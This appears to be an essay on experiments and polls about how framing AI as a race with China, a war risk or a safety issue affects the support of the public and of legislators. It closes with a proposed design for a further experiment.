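Only the war-risk message had a clear effect. GovAI reports that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but that figure seems to refer to the average answer, which fell from about 0.6 to 0.4 on a scale from −2 to 2 among people who gave an opinion. The share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose by six.

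The nationalist message did not make people more supportive of military AI. This is weak evidence against the fear that talk of a race easily persuades the public, because the control group had also just read about an arms race with China, so the experiment compared a stronger race message with a weaker one. With about 500 people in each group, it also had about a 50% chance of missing a true six-point difference in the share of people who agreed.

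The warning about war and the appeal to humanity shared the same paragraph about accidents, but Hawking's hopeful ending may have softened the appeal. The result therefore doesn't establish that a warning about war works better. It could also be luck. Three messages and two questions made six comparisons, and if no message had any effect, six independent tests at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one positive result about a quarter of the time.

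The experiment measured support for moving faster on military AI and for cooperating with China, but not for binding rules on AI companies. Answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), so people who wanted more military AI were hardly less likely to want cooperation. A politician who promises both may be giving many voters what they want.

Researchers seem not to have run any later experiments on race messages, although they have run larger ones on other questions about AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran one on AI's economic effects with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Before its experimental part, the survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people whether AI was an opportunity or a risk, how predictable its consequences were, whether it needed regulation, and whether their country should work with others even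 if that meant giving up some sovereignty. Because these questions came before the experiment, the answers cannot show whether a description of the danger would change anyone's view.

### What opinion polls add

Polls in 2026 seem to conflict on whether Americans care more about safety or about beating China, probably largely because their questions differ.

Many people support American leadership in AI when a question mentions no downsides. In a June survey of American adults by Pew Research Center (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Overall, 43% called it extremely or very important, and 22% called it not too important or not important at all. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* asked respondents to rate the importance of U.S. leadership from 0 (unimportant) to 10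 (critical to the national interest), and concluded that the public broadly agreed with the White House about an AI race.

When a survey question makes people choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China, more choose safety. In an April 2026 survey described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result, but a coalition of artists that campaigns for responsible AI use paid for that poll.

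A person can, without contradiction, want America to lead and still choose safety when forced to choose between them. The forced choice is closer to the decision legislators face, but it assumes that rules would make the United States lose its lead, which is disputed. A pollster could isolate the effect of wording by giving each version of the question to a random half of the same sample.

The 2019 survey also asked Americans whom they trusted to develop AI. About 49% had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military, 38% in the National Security Agency and 30% in the civilian government. If that pattern still holds, putting security institutions in charge of AI may reassure more people than putting a civilian regulator in charge. The same respondents rated the importance of managing different dangers on a scale from 0 to 3. GovAI's *Appendix C* gives averages of 2.59 for cyber-attacks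 and 2.47 for AI failures that could kill a tenth of humanity or more. Respondents considered both important but rated the smaller, more familiar danger slightly higher.

### An experiment on legislators' attention

Many people in Washington believe that officials respond to arguments about China more than to any others. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. One experiment has tested a similar claim on state legislators.

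For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI. They randomly varied whether an email told a story, gave expert information or only described the think tank, and whether it stressed technological competition or ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial-recognition error.

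Schiff and Schiff measured whether anyone in each office clicked on a link, or signed up for or attended an online seminar. Stories raised engagement by 34% over the plain description, and expert information raised it by 28%. These increases are relative, so if 10 in 100 offices had responded to the plain description, about 13 would have responded to a story. Competition and ethics framings did equally well. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, add that this was true regardless of party.

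The result contradicts the belief that only China gets attention, at least in state legislatures. But a click takes little effort, and a legislator may read about China to argue for faster development or for tighter rules. The experiment did not measure support for either. It also took place before ChatGPT's release, and none of its emails presented AI as a danger to human survival.

Ordinary surveys of policymakers cannot show how the answers would have changed if the danger had been described differently. Schiff, for example, in *How new issues become polarized*, uses answers from 129 state legislators in 44 states to study whether AI policy is becoming more partisan. The 2026 survey of national-security practitioners, which has the same limit, recorded how worried they were about loss of control.

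### The experiment that is still missing

No published experiment seems to have tested whether these framings change the policies that legislators or officials support. Such an experiment could give four groups the same short account of the Hugging Face breach. One group would read only that account, and the other three would each also read one framing of the breach, as a warning for humanity, a threat to American infrastructure, or a reason to stay ahead of China.

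The researchers would then need separate questions about compulsory testing, faster development and talks with China. A single question about "action on AI" would hide the most important possibility, that a security message increases support for both rules and faster development. They could also let each participant choose between a briefing on AI testing and one on American competitiveness, and record the choice. A second survey some weeks later would show whether any effect lasted.

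Finding enough participants would be hard. If about half of the control group supported compulsory testing, detecting a ten-point change four times out of five would take about 390 people in each group, or nearly 1,600 in all. Congress has only 535 members. There are enough state legislators, but more than a fifth would have to reply. Congressional staff may be the best choice, because there are thousands of them and they write much of the legislation.
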